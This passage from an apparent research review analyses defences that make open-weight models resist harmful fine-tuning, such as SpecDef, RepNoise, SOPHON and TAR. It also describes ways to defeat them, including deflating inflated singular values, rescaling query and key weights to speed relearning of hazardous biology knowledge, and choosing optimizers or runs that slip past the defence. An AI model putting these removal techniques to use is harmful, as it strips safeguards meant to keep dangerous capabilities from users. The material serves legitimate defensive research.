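Each entry in the SpecDef result tables gives the average number of steps until the attack either reached a score of 60% or diverged, meaning that the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had doubled. For a strongly defended model, an entry of "10 steps" means that training had ruined the model by step 10, which Rosati, Zeng and colleagues count as a success for the defence.

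They attacked two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the AdamW optimizer, using three random seeds per setting. In the first attack, they retrained a model on WMDP-bio after an unlearning method called ELM had degraded its biological knowledge. In the second, they trained the ordinary model on BeaverTails. The table shows two of the five learning rates.

| Attack and learning rate | No SpecDef | $\alpha = 1{,}000$ | $\alpha = 10{,}000$ | $\alpha = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
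|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-bio, $10^{-6}$ | 120 | 176, some runs diverged | 13, all diverged | 10, all diverged |
| WMDP-bio, $10^{-5}$ | 26 | 16, all diverged | 10, all diverged | 10, all diverged |
| BeaverTails, $10^{-6}$ | 293 | 33, some runs diverged | 13, some runs diverged | 10, all diverged |
| BeaverTails, $10^{-5}$ | 63 | 13, some runs diverged | 10, some runs diverged | 10, all diverged |

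On WMDP-bio, a multiplier of 2,500 was enough to make every run diverge at all five rates. BeaverTails was harder to defend against. Where only some runs diverged and the average is this low, at least one of the others must have stopped because it reached the harmful target. At $\alpha = 10{,}000$ and a rate of $10^{-6}$, the reported average and spread imply that reaching the target took at most about 20 steps, compared with 293 without SpecDef, so the defence made a successful attack at least 14 times faster.

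At the higher rate, all three runs stopped at step 10 with an average harmfulness of 27% and a spread of 44 points. These figures would fit one run near 78% and two near 1%, in which case an attacker could discard the two ruined models and keep the third.

Inflating the weights also enlarges the gradients, which can speed up an attack. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues intend SpecDef to be used with multipliers high enough to make training diverge. But the developer has to choose one multiplier before release, and how high it must be depends on the attacker's data and optimizer.

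GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern in an attack with LoRA. Without SpecDef, the attack needed 193 to 580 steps, depending on which of three learning rates it used. With a multiplier of 1,000 and the lowest rate, the runs stopped after an average of 16 steps with an average score of 67%, and at least one succeeded without diverging. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged at all three rates.

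Some optimizers estimate the curvature and adapt to it, which could in principle cancel the effect of SpecDef. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried three of them on the WMDP-bio task. Sophia and AdaHessian both estimate the curvature for individual weights. All runs diverged at a multiplier of 1,000 with Sophia and 10,000 with AdaHessian.

Muon, which evens out the size of an update across directions, worked best against SpecDef. At its highest learning rate, it needed 316 steps without SpecDef and an average of 140 with a multiplier of 1,000, and no run diverged. At the lowest rate, the attack on the model without SpecDef had reached only 29% accuracy when it ended after 765 steps, while the model with a multiplier of 1,000 averaged 53% after 335 steps. Muon runs all diverged at every learning rate only when the multiplier was 100,000.

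SpecDef with multipliers of 1,000, 100,000 and a billion changed the model's scores on MMLU and three tests of reasoning and common sense by at most one point. The scores would not change at all in exact arithmetic, so these tests mainly check for rounding errors.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also applied SpecDef to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 after an earlier method had removed its ability to produce nudity. After retraining, a detector counted an average of 311 instances of nudity in 205 images from the model without SpecDef and none from the model with it. A generator that no longer produces recognizable images would also score zero, so this result does not show that the model remained usable after the attack.

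### The cost of undoing it

All these attackers trained the model as they received it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove that an attacker who knows about the defence can restore fast training by bringing the inflated singular values back down, using resources that grow linearly with the size of the model being trained. The proof applies directly to feed-forward networks, and they extend it to other common architectures under additional technical conditions.

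A second theorem shows that any defence that leaves the outputs the same and can raise the curvature as far as the developer likes must work through the weight matrices. The attack therefore covers every defence of this type. The theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices, such as activation functions, can amplify changes only up to a limit.

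The step counts do not guarantee resistance when a defender raises $L$, but they are useful to an attacker who lowers it, because a small $L$ guarantees that training succeeds within a limited number of steps.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured what it takes to undo the defence on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model whose refusals an attacker can normally remove in ten training steps. Defending every layer increased the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters. To undo the defence, the attacker had to enlarge the defended model further, by a factor of about four when the defence used a multiplier of 100,000, about six when it used a million, and about ten when it used ten million.

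A hundredfold increase in the multiplier raised the size of the attacker's model by a factor of 2.5. This exceeds the factor of 1.4 that the theory's logarithmic growth would give, but it is still a small gain for the defender relative to the increase in the multiplier.

In the one case with detailed figures, the attacker's model had 4.99 billion parameters. Its memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The paper gives these figures for the tenfold case, but they fit the sixfold case better, because 4.99 billion is only 5.7 times 876 million. If ten steps were again enough, the attack would take 75 seconds instead of 27.

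The attacker's model was 14 times larger than the original, which had 360 million parameters, so the defence multiplier would be about 14 if the number of steps returned to its original level. The same factor would raise the price of the $42 attack on a model with 6.9 billion parameters to about $580. The attacker would also need enough memory for the larger model, which could mean renting many more chips if the model is very large.

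The researchers only had enough compute to test the attack on Llama-3.1-8B with one defended layer. The model without inflated weights needed 80 steps to relearn WMDP-bio. After the defence was undone, the model with inflated weights needed 130 steps for a multiplier of 100,000, 100 for a million and 30 for a billion.

The linear estimate is an upper limit on the resources an attacker needs. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues consider general attacks that need fewer resources unlikely, but they do not prove that none exists. They also say that SpecDef in its published form is not designed to hide its changes and is not secure against someone who recognizes them. A developer who uses it therefore can't guarantee even a 14-fold increase.

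Their conclusion that every method of slowing harmful training is open to this attack goes further than the theorems. It also depends on their case against alternatives such as poor local minima, which they base on earlier research rather than a proof. The second theorem doesn't cover defences that change the model's outputs or raise the curvature only by a limited amount.

### Accidents and determined attackers

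Rosati, Zeng and colleagues recommend methods like SpecDef only for a "safety" setting, in which nobody is trying to defeat the defence. They distinguish this from a "security" setting, which has a motivated attacker.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without the user intending it. With a high enough multiplier, running a standard training script on a SpecDef model ruins the model instead of producing a working one with weaker refusals. The same could apply to a system that learns to exploit flaws in its reward during further training.

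The defence also stops legitimate users from fine-tuning the model. Someone who wants to adapt it to medical records or a new language will probably choose another model or look for a way to remove the defence. This matters less to a developer who expects customers to use the model as it is.

The defence makes a deliberate attacker do some extra engineering work and use a moderate amount of extra compute. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues expect this to deter people with little skill or money, but not a state that wants help with weapons. It no longer deters anyone once someone publishes a copy of the model with the defence removed.

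### Guarantees for one kind of data

A defence that slowed only harmful training would burden ordinary users much less. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest doing this by inflating only the singular values whose directions matter most for harmful data. *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (July 2026), by Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues, concerns this more selective approach. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues group it with the February paper as work on curvature changes that preserve the model's outputs, with convergence guarantees that hold under specified assumptions about the attack.

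A distribution here is the source of the training examples, such as all the questions an attacker might write about one subject. The developer only ever has a sample from it. A finite-sample guarantee bounds how far the result from a sample of a given size can be from the true value, with a stated probability.

In the simplest case, the developer measures the curvature along one direction, chosen in advance, on $n$ independent examples that each give a value between 0 and $b$. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives

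$$|\text{sample average} - \text{true average}| \le b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 1,000 examples and a probability of 99%, the error is at most about 5% of $b$. A developer who picks the direction after looking at the same examples needs a wider margin.

A guarantee of this kind holds for new examples from the same source, but not if an attacker trains on a different kind of data. It also can't separate harmful from harmless training when both produce the same curvature.

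The assumptions about the attack matter just as much. The linear-cost attack also applies to a selective defence if it slows training by inflating weight matrices. Even if the developer estimates it precisely, a bound on the curvature of harmful data does not by itself give a lower bound on the number of training steps.

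## Whether removing information guarantees slow relearning

A certificate could instead be based on how much harmful information the released model contains. If the weights contain no information about a subject, an attacker has to teach the model that subject from scratch, which seems bound to take many training steps. Data filtering and unlearning draw on this intuition.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues built RepNoise on this idea. Their defence pushes the model's activations on harmful text (the numbers that its layers pass to one another) towards random noise. They support the method with a theorem that fine-tuning is least likely to reach harmful weights if the starting model's activations contain as little information as possible about the harmful text. However, the proof simplifies the training process by setting to zero a term that depends on the curvature of the loss. They acknowledge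 that this term might matter a great deal.

Experiments on unlearning show that models relearn easily when the information is still in their weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. They chose facts that nobody could infer from the others. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so the weights must still have held them. A certificate needs a different claim, that relearning is slow whenever the information is gone.

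### Two measures of information

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B).$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, measured in bits, and $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $B$. The mutual information is the difference between them. Suppose $A$ is a label equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so $H(A)$ is 1 bit. If the label can always be determined from $B$, the mutual information is 1 bit. If knowing $B$ always raises the probability of one label to 3/4, it is about 0.19 bits. If $B$ is independent of the label, it is zero.

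Unlearning researchers often measure the mutual information between the correct label and a model's representation, the activations from which it produces its answer. When the mutual information is zero, no method can predict the label better with the representation than without it.

For filtering, the mutual information is between the weights and the harmful data. If someone draws harmful documents at random from a large collection and a filter removes every one of them before training, the weights cannot depend on which documents were drawn, so the mutual information is zero. This measure covers only the documents drawn, and the model may still have learned much of the same material from others that passed the filter. Real filters also miss some harmful documents. In a test by O'Brien and colleagues, their keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents.

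Deeb and Roger apply a similar standard to single facts. For example, an unlearning method has fully removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 if the resulting weights would not be predictably different had the year been 1949.

### Rescaling changes the speed but not the information

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues argue that neither the information in a model's outputs about the labels nor the information in its weights about the training data can by itself certify slow recovery. They start from rescaling that doesn't change the model's outputs, such as multiplying the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$. Both amounts of information stay the same, the first because the outputs are unchanged and the second because anyone can reverse the rescaling.

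The rescaling does change training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) explains that the gradient for the query weights shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ and the gradient for the key weights grows by the same factor. With $\alpha = 8$, a step of plain gradient descent moves the query weights an eighth as far, and those weights are now eight times as large, so their relative change is 64 times smaller. The relative change in the key weights is 64 times larger. An attacker could get the same effect on the unrescaled model by dividing the query learning rate by 64 and multiplying the key learning rate by 64. With Adam, whose steps depend little on gradient size, the factors would be about 8.

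Long before researchers studied tamper resistance, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proved that rescaling the layers of a common type of network can change its gradient and Hessian without changing its outputs. In *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) used this property to speed up training. At chosen points in training, their algorithm searches equivalent settings of the weights for the one with the largest gradient, moves there and continues with ordinary gradient descent.

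A certificate based only on information must give every rescaled version of a model the same number of steps, and that number has to be correct for all of them. It therefore cannot exceed the recovery time of the fastest version:

$$B \le \inf_{g}\, \tau(T_g\theta; A),$$

where $T_g\theta$ runs through the rescaled versions of the released weights $\theta$, and $A$ is the attack. In one demonstration, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rescaled a language model with 14 million parameters in six ways and trained each version to memorize the same 128 random pairs of items and words. The versions needed between 865 and 1,825 steps to reach the same loss. An information-based certificate that covers all six can promise at most 865.

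This ceiling applies even if the attacker never rescales the model, because the developer might have released the fast version. If the attacker can rescale, the ceiling applies to every kind of certificate, because the attacker can always produce the fast version. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also construct a model that contains no information and recovers immediately. This rules out the possibility that even the fastest version is slow, which would have allowed a useful guarantee despite the ceiling.

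### One step from zero information

Their model simplifies the earlier two-weight example to a single weight $a$. It outputs $aX$, where the input $X$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the harmful task is again to output $X$. The developer releases the model with $a = 0$, so its output is always zero and contains no information about the right answer. The attacker's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$, whose gradient at the released weight is $-1$. One step with a learning rate of 1 therefore gives $a = 1$, and the model performs the task perfectly.

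Complete filtering can produce the same model. Suppose the model has other weights for a harmless task, and the developer trains only those weights, on harmless data, leaving $a$ at zero. Then the weights contain no information about the harmful data either, but the attack still takes one step and doesn't affect the harmless task. A certificate that covers this model and depends only on either kind of information therefore can't guarantee that an attack takes more than one step.

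The example works because the input already contains everything the task requires, so the attacker only has to connect it to the output. A language model trained on ordinary biology may likewise already contain what some hazardous questions require, but we can't tell from a one-weight model how often this is true. A developer could object that nobody releases such a model, and could limit the certificate to a class that excludes it. The developer would then have to specify what makes that class slow to train, which would be a claim about training rather than about information.

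A larger demonstration used a frozen language model with 160 million parameters and a small trainable matrix that fed a news classifier. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues set the matrix to zero, so the classifier received the same input for every article, and then trained only the matrix. In the median run, accuracy on the four news categories passed 70% after one step, and accuracy averaged 85% at the end of training. When they scaled down the frozen layer before the matrix by a factor of 50, the same attack took 306 steps. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 2,500 would exactly cancel that delay.

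The classifier and the layer before the matrix came from a model that had already learned to sort news articles, so their weights still held information about the task even though the representation held none. The demonstration supports the argument about representations but does not test the argument about filtering.

### The order of training examples

Models that contain the same information can also differ in recovery time because they were trained on the harmful data at different points. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show this with another model, whose only weight, $\theta$, is also its output. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. One example is harmful, and its label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The others are safe and have the label zero. The loss on each example is half the squared difference between $\theta$ and the label.

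The harmful example moves the weight to $0.5Y$, provided that only safe examples came before it. Each safe example that follows halves the weight. The developer releases the result, and the attacker trains on the harmful example with a learning rate of 0.1, which multiplies the loss by $0.9^2 = 0.81$ at every step. The attack succeeds when the loss is at most 0.01. If the harmful example came last, the loss starts at $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.125$, and the attack takes

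$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln(0.125/0.01)}{-2\ln 0.9} \right\rceil = 12 \text{ steps}.$$

| Safe examples after the harmful one | Released weight | Starting loss | Information about $Y$ | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.5Y$ | 0.125 | 1 bit | 12 |
| 1 | $0.25Y$ | 0.281 | 1 bit | 16 |
| 2 | $0.125Y$ | 0.383 | 1 bit | 18 |
| 10 | about $0.0005Y$ | 0.4995 | 1 bit | 19 |
| Harmful example filtered out | 0 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 19 |

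The sign of the weight reveals $Y$ however small the weight becomes, so every unfiltered model retains the full bit. Yet an unfiltered model later trained on ten safe examples is as slow to attack as the filtered one. The full bit is guaranteed to survive only with unlimited precision. Computers round very small numbers to zero, so enough safe examples would eventually erase the sign.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues looked for the same effect in the 160-million-parameter language model. They inserted a fixed block of training on a target task at different points in a stream of ordinary text. Recovery tended to be faster when the block came later. Near the end of the stream, recovery time dropped sharply for news classification and by less for text generation. They did not measure whether the information in these models stayed the same.

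### An unlearned classifier

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues tested an actual unlearning procedure on BERT-Tiny, the small language model mentioned earlier. They trained the model to sort news into four categories, then scrambled its representations of two, world news and business. Accuracy on those two fell from 92% to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

They estimated the remaining information by training a simple classifier on the model's last layer. By this estimate, the unlearned model retained less information about the two categories than a network with random weights, at 0.115 nats against 0.140 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Yet it relearned the categories in 252 steps on average, while the random network had not learned them after 1,000. The estimate doesn't establish the true amounts, because a different classifier might have extracted more information from either network.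 But the result does show that a low estimate from such a classifier doesn't reliably predict slow relearning.

In the single-seed comparison described earlier, rescaling cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, although the measured representations stayed the same. Both versions recovered fastest at the highest of the three learning rates tested, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the gap.

### A new test of the filtered language models

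Rosati, Carbo and colleagues attacked the filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model and its unfiltered counterpart to compare them. Each attack made one pass over 1,172 WMDP-bio questions, using plain gradient descent on batches of four. This took 293 steps, compared with about 10,000 in the original attack by O'Brien and colleagues. They ran the attack three times on each version, changing only the order of the questions. The table gives the averages at the end of the attack, except for the step counts, which are medians.

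| Model | Query weights multiplied by | First step at 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Accuracy on 100 unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Rescaling alone could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artifact of how the weights are scaled, and that filtering may provide little or no resistance once an attacker takes scaling into account.

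The results are too limited to support that conclusion. The comparison gives the filtered model a scaling that speeds it up, but gives the unfiltered model either its original scaling or one that slows it down. An attacker would choose the fastest scaling for each model, and the test did not include an unfiltered model with its query weights multiplied by 8. If that change also sped up the unfiltered model, the gap between the two would reappear.

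On unseen questions, a gap of six percentage points remained after rescaling. With only 100 questions, the standard error of each accuracy is about five points, and repeating the attack on the same questions doesn't remove this uncertainty, so the gap could be due to chance. The step counts are also coarse, because the researchers measured accuracy every 25 steps and the two models originally differed by only 25 steps.

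Multiple-choice accuracy is a weak measure of what the models learned about biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-bio, slightly more than the filtered model achieved on unseen questions without rescaling. Three other language models could all answer 32% of the questions without seeing the question text. O'Brien and colleagues excluded those questions from their main multiple-choice test, but the new attack used the full set, so some of the improvement may have come from learning such shortcuts.

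There is also little reason to think that scaling caused the original gap. In the eight public models Kim examined, balancing the query and key weights, along with other paired weights, required factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. If the two models from O'Brien and colleagues are similarly balanced, factors of 8 and 1/24 are far outside the range that ordinary training produces. The new test does establish that a short attack with one optimizer and one learning rate can't measure how much of a recovery gap comes from missing information. Measuring the effect of filtering would require searching for the best scaling of both models and training them long enough to learn the subject.

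### What removal can still achieve

Filtering and unlearning can each raise the starting loss or change the weights in ways that slow an attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues object only to treating the absence of information as a guarantee of slow relearning, without a further argument about how training will proceed.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide evidence that a model's training history affects relearning speed in practice. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English one until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. A third model, trained from random weights only to imitate the English one, learned Korean about as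 slowly as the English one did. Never having seen the data slowed relearning here, although the experiment did not include rescaling.

Developers may also be able to slow relearning more than filtering alone does. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted subject during pretraining. In small models, an attacker then needed 1.4 to 1.5 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. The suppressed models took more tokens to attack even though they presumably depend more on the unwanted text, which the developer used in the suppression training.

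Removing all information about the answers from a representation guarantees that no method can extract them from it before the model is retrained. Removal can also set a minimum on the data an attacker needs. If the weights contain nothing about a thousand independent facts that nobody could guess, the attacker has to supply all thousand. This minimum applies to data rather than training steps, because one batch can contain many facts, and it offers little protection when the facts are easy to find in published papers.

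## Experiments with defences trained against simulated attacks

A developer can also train a model to resist fine-tuning without first finding a property of the weights that slows learning. The developer simulates a fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, measures how far it got, and changes the original so that the same attack would make less progress. The evidence for this approach comes from experiments on image classifiers, image generators and language models.

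### The two-level objective

In each round, the developer copies the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for $K$ steps, as an attacker would. The developer then tests the copy on harmful examples that the simulated attack did not use, and updates $\theta$ so that the copy would have done worse on them. Training on harmless data at the same time keeps the model useful. The whole procedure approximately solves

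$$\min_\theta\;\; \lambda_{\text{def}}\;\mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(A_K(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{keep}}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

$A_K(\theta)$ is the weights after $K$ steps of attack $A$. The defender's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}$ is low when the attacked copy is still safe, and the simplest choice is the negative of the attacker's loss. $\mathbb{E}_A$ averages over the simulated attacks, which may differ in data, learning rates and optimizers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}$ is the loss of the original weights on harmless data. The two factors $\lambda$ set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

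The objective has two levels because $A_K(\theta)$ is the result of training. The attacker's training forms an inner loop inside the developer's outer loop. The technique comes from meta-learning, where researchers look for starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly, but here the developer wants weights that make the model learn one kind of task slowly.

For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the chain rule gives the exact gradient of the defender's loss:

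$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta_K) = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{K-1})\;\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta_K),$$

where $\theta_K = A_K(\theta)$ and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at step $t$. Computing this for a large model is very expensive, so most of these defences drop all the factors in brackets. They compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones, which is called a first-order approximation.

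A model with one weight illustrates the effect of a single defensive update. Let the attacker's loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, the attacker's learning rate 0.1 and the released weight 0. After ten simulated steps, the weight is 0.651 and the loss is 0.061. The gradient at that point is $-0.349$. A defender who uses this gradient to raise the attacker's loss, with a learning rate of 1, moves the released weight to $-0.349$. The same ten-step attack then ends at a loss of 0.111, which is 82% higher, but the number of steps needed to bring the loss down to 0.01 rises only from 19 to 22. The defender's objective rewards a high loss after a fixed number of steps, and a large increase in that loss can add only a few steps to the attacker's recovery time.

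The objective also averages over attacks, so it can improve even if one simulated attack remains fast.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, stated the aim in terms of cost. They wanted harmful fine-tuning to be so expensive that an attacker would do better to start from scratch, and they defined two measures of how much the released weights help. For an attacker with $n$ examples, $D_n$, the help is

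$$\max_{A}\, M\big(A(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{A}\, M\big(A(\theta_{\text{rand}}, D_n)\big),$$

where $M$ is performance on the harmful task and $\theta_{\text{rand}}$ are random starting weights. Each maximum is over the training settings the attacker can try. The other measure is the compute an attacker saves by starting from $\theta$ instead of $\theta_{\text{rand}}$ to reach a set level of performance. A perfect defence would bring both to zero or below. Henderson and colleagues tested only the measure based on data and left compute to future work.

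The experiment used BERT-Tiny and short professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognize a person's profession but resist learning to recognize gender. With the pronouns left in, even a randomly initialized model learned gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so the researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" so that pretraining would make a difference to learning gender.

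An algorithm called MLAC trained the defence for 50,000 rounds. The easiest way to raise the loss on a question with two possible answers is to give the wrong one every time, but an attacker could undo that by swapping the labels. MLAC therefore applies the best linear correction to the outputs of the simulated attacker's copy of the model before measuring its loss.

The test attacker tried 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers. It chose among them using the full evaluation set, which favours the attacker. The defended model still learned gender about as poorly as a model with random weights at every dataset size tested. An older method, which removes gender information from the activations without simulating any fine-tuning, had no visible effect once the attacker had fine-tuned the model. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough for the defence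 to produce near-random performance, although the test attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps.

These results showed that the approach can work on a very small model with one blocked task. They provide little evidence about the resources needed to attack a large language model, where an attacker starting from random weights would have to repeat the pretraining.

### SOPHON and non-fine-tunable learning

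Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, extended the method to larger image models and called the goal non-fine-tunable learning. Fine-tuning on a restricted domain should cost at least about as much as training from scratch, while performance on the original domain stays the same. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{restricted}},\,\phi}\,\mathcal{L}\big(\phi(f_\theta(x))\big) + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{original}}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x)\big),$$

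where $f_\theta$ is the model, $\phi$ a randomly chosen way of fine-tuning it, and $\mu$ the weight on the original task.

SOPHON alternates between two loops. In the suppression loop, it fine-tunes a copy of the model for 50 steps with the Adam optimizer, at a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ and a batch size between 50 and 250. The copy is either the full model or the model with a new, random final layer. SOPHON adds up the copy's errors measured after each step, so the update reflects the whole path of the attack and not just its end. In the reinforcement loop, it takes one ordinary training step on the original domain. Deng and colleagues ran 800 rounds on three chips, with each chip simulating one attack per round, for a total of 120,000 simulated steps.

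#### Why ordinary losses fail

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient for that class's output score has size $1-p$, so it shrinks as the model improves, and training settles down. When a defender trains to raise the loss instead, the updates grow as the defence succeeds, because the gradient rises from 0.1 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. The loss also has no upper limit. In the failed runs that Deng and colleagues show, the loss jumped abruptly or became undefined.

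They replaced it with losses whose gradients shrink as the model gets worse. Inverse cross-entropy is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ICE}} = -\log(1 - p).$$

Its gradient for the correct class's score has size $p$, which goes to zero as the model stops choosing that class. Another option pushes the predictions towards equal probabilities for all $C$ classes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLU}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log(C\,p_j).$$

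This version needs no labels, so it suppresses every classification task on the restricted images. Inverse cross-entropy suppresses only the labelled task. For example, inverse cross-entropy could make a model bad at inferring race from photographs of faces without affecting other uses of those photographs.

Diffusion image generators learn to predict the noise in a corrupted image, usually by minimizing the squared error. Maximizing that error is unstable for the same reason, so SOPHON trains the attacked copy to predict zero noise instead. Deng and colleagues saw no instability in more than 200 runs with the two classification losses.

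#### Results and the comparison with training from scratch

In the main test, the model had learned ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, and the attacker wanted it to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The table shows the attacker's accuracy after different numbers of passes over the data. Twenty passes took 5,000 steps.

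| Starting point and layers trained | 1 pass | 5 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 49.1% | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| Original model, all layers | 42.8% | 78.5% | 84.8% |
| SOPHON, all layers | 10.0% | 10.5% | 15.2% |
| SOPHON, all layers, new final layer | 10.0% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| SOPHON, only a new final layer | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.4% |

The defence lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%. An older defence that makes a model bad at the restricted task without simulating fine-tuning failed completely, with the model reaching 84.4% accuracy after 20 passes.

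Results were similar for four other restricted datasets, two of digits and two of everyday objects, where accuracy after fine-tuning stayed between 9% and 20%. They also held for five classifier architectures with 10 to 54 million parameters. The defence was weakest on a VGG network, which reached 18% accuracy. In a test with a diffusion model, the restricted domain was photographs of faces. After 20 passes, the protected model had an error of 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

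Most of these attacks used gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$. Other optimizers did better. Adadelta, which adapts the step size for each weight, reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes. Accuracy was still rising with three adaptive optimizers, so Deng and colleagues continued for another 30 passes. Adadelta then reached 78.8% and Adam 75.6%, 13 and 10 percentage points better than training from scratch.

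Adagrad averaged 49.8% with a spread of 32 points over five runs. Three runs near 76% and two near 10% would give these figures, and an attacker could keep one of the runs near 76%.

Fine-tuning the protected model for 20 passes with momentum gave a worse classifier than training from scratch, but 50 passes with Adam or Adadelta gave a better one. The unprotected model had reached 78.5% in five passes, so the defence multiplier for the 50-pass attacks was around ten. SOPHON had simulated Adam, so the Adam attack succeeded by running for longer rather than by using an unfamiliar method.

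Training from scratch is also a less demanding comparison here than it would be for a language model. It takes 20 passes over a small set of images, whereas training a language model from scratch requires an enormous amount of text. Deng and colleagues did not test language models, and their tests with LoRA were preliminary.

### RepNoise

RepNoise has the same purpose but does not simulate attacks. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues combine three terms:

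$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}.$$

The stability term is the loss on harmless text. The ascent term is the loss on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The noise term measures, layer by layer, how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weights.

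The attacks fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-answer pairs from BeaverTails. The table gives the average harmfulness of the model's answers after the attack, scored from 0 to 1 by an automated classifier, at the lowest and highest of three learning rates.

| Defence | 1,000 pairs, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10,000 pairs, $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1,000 pairs, $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10,000 pairs, $8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
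|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Ascent only | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Ascent and stability | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise, all three terms | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The noise term therefore accounts for nearly all of the resistance. Raising the harmful loss on the released model delays the weakest attack slightly and does nothing against the stronger ones. In another test, the attacker trained the model to continue toxic text, making four passes over 351 examples. Toxicity after the attack was at most 0.07 with RepNoise and between 0.40 and 0.74 without a defence.

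The attack examples were new to the defended model but came from the same dataset as the examples used to build the defence. The highest learning rate was less than three times the lowest.

### TAR on language models

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the two-level objective to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any simulated attack, TAR installs an ordinary safeguard by training the model to map each token of hazardous text to a fixed random set of activations. Without this step, the finished model answered 47% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before any attack, compared with 28% for the full method and 25% for guessing.

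TAR then makes 750 updates against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. For biology, the simulated attackers use AdamW at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ or $4 \times 10^{-5}$, with batches of 64 and three kinds of data. To save compute, TAR treats intermediate points of each simulated attack as shorter attacks and measures the defender's loss at some of them. With one simulated attack per update, the defender runs 48,000 attack steps, 96 times as many as in a 500-step test attack.

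When the researchers used a defender's loss that simply maximized the attacker's cross-entropy, the model learned to make that cross-entropy explode in the first few steps, and then the attack recovered. They instead maximized entropy, which pushes the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens, and this kept the attacker's loss high and flat throughout the simulated attack. A further term keeps the activations on harmless text close to their original values.

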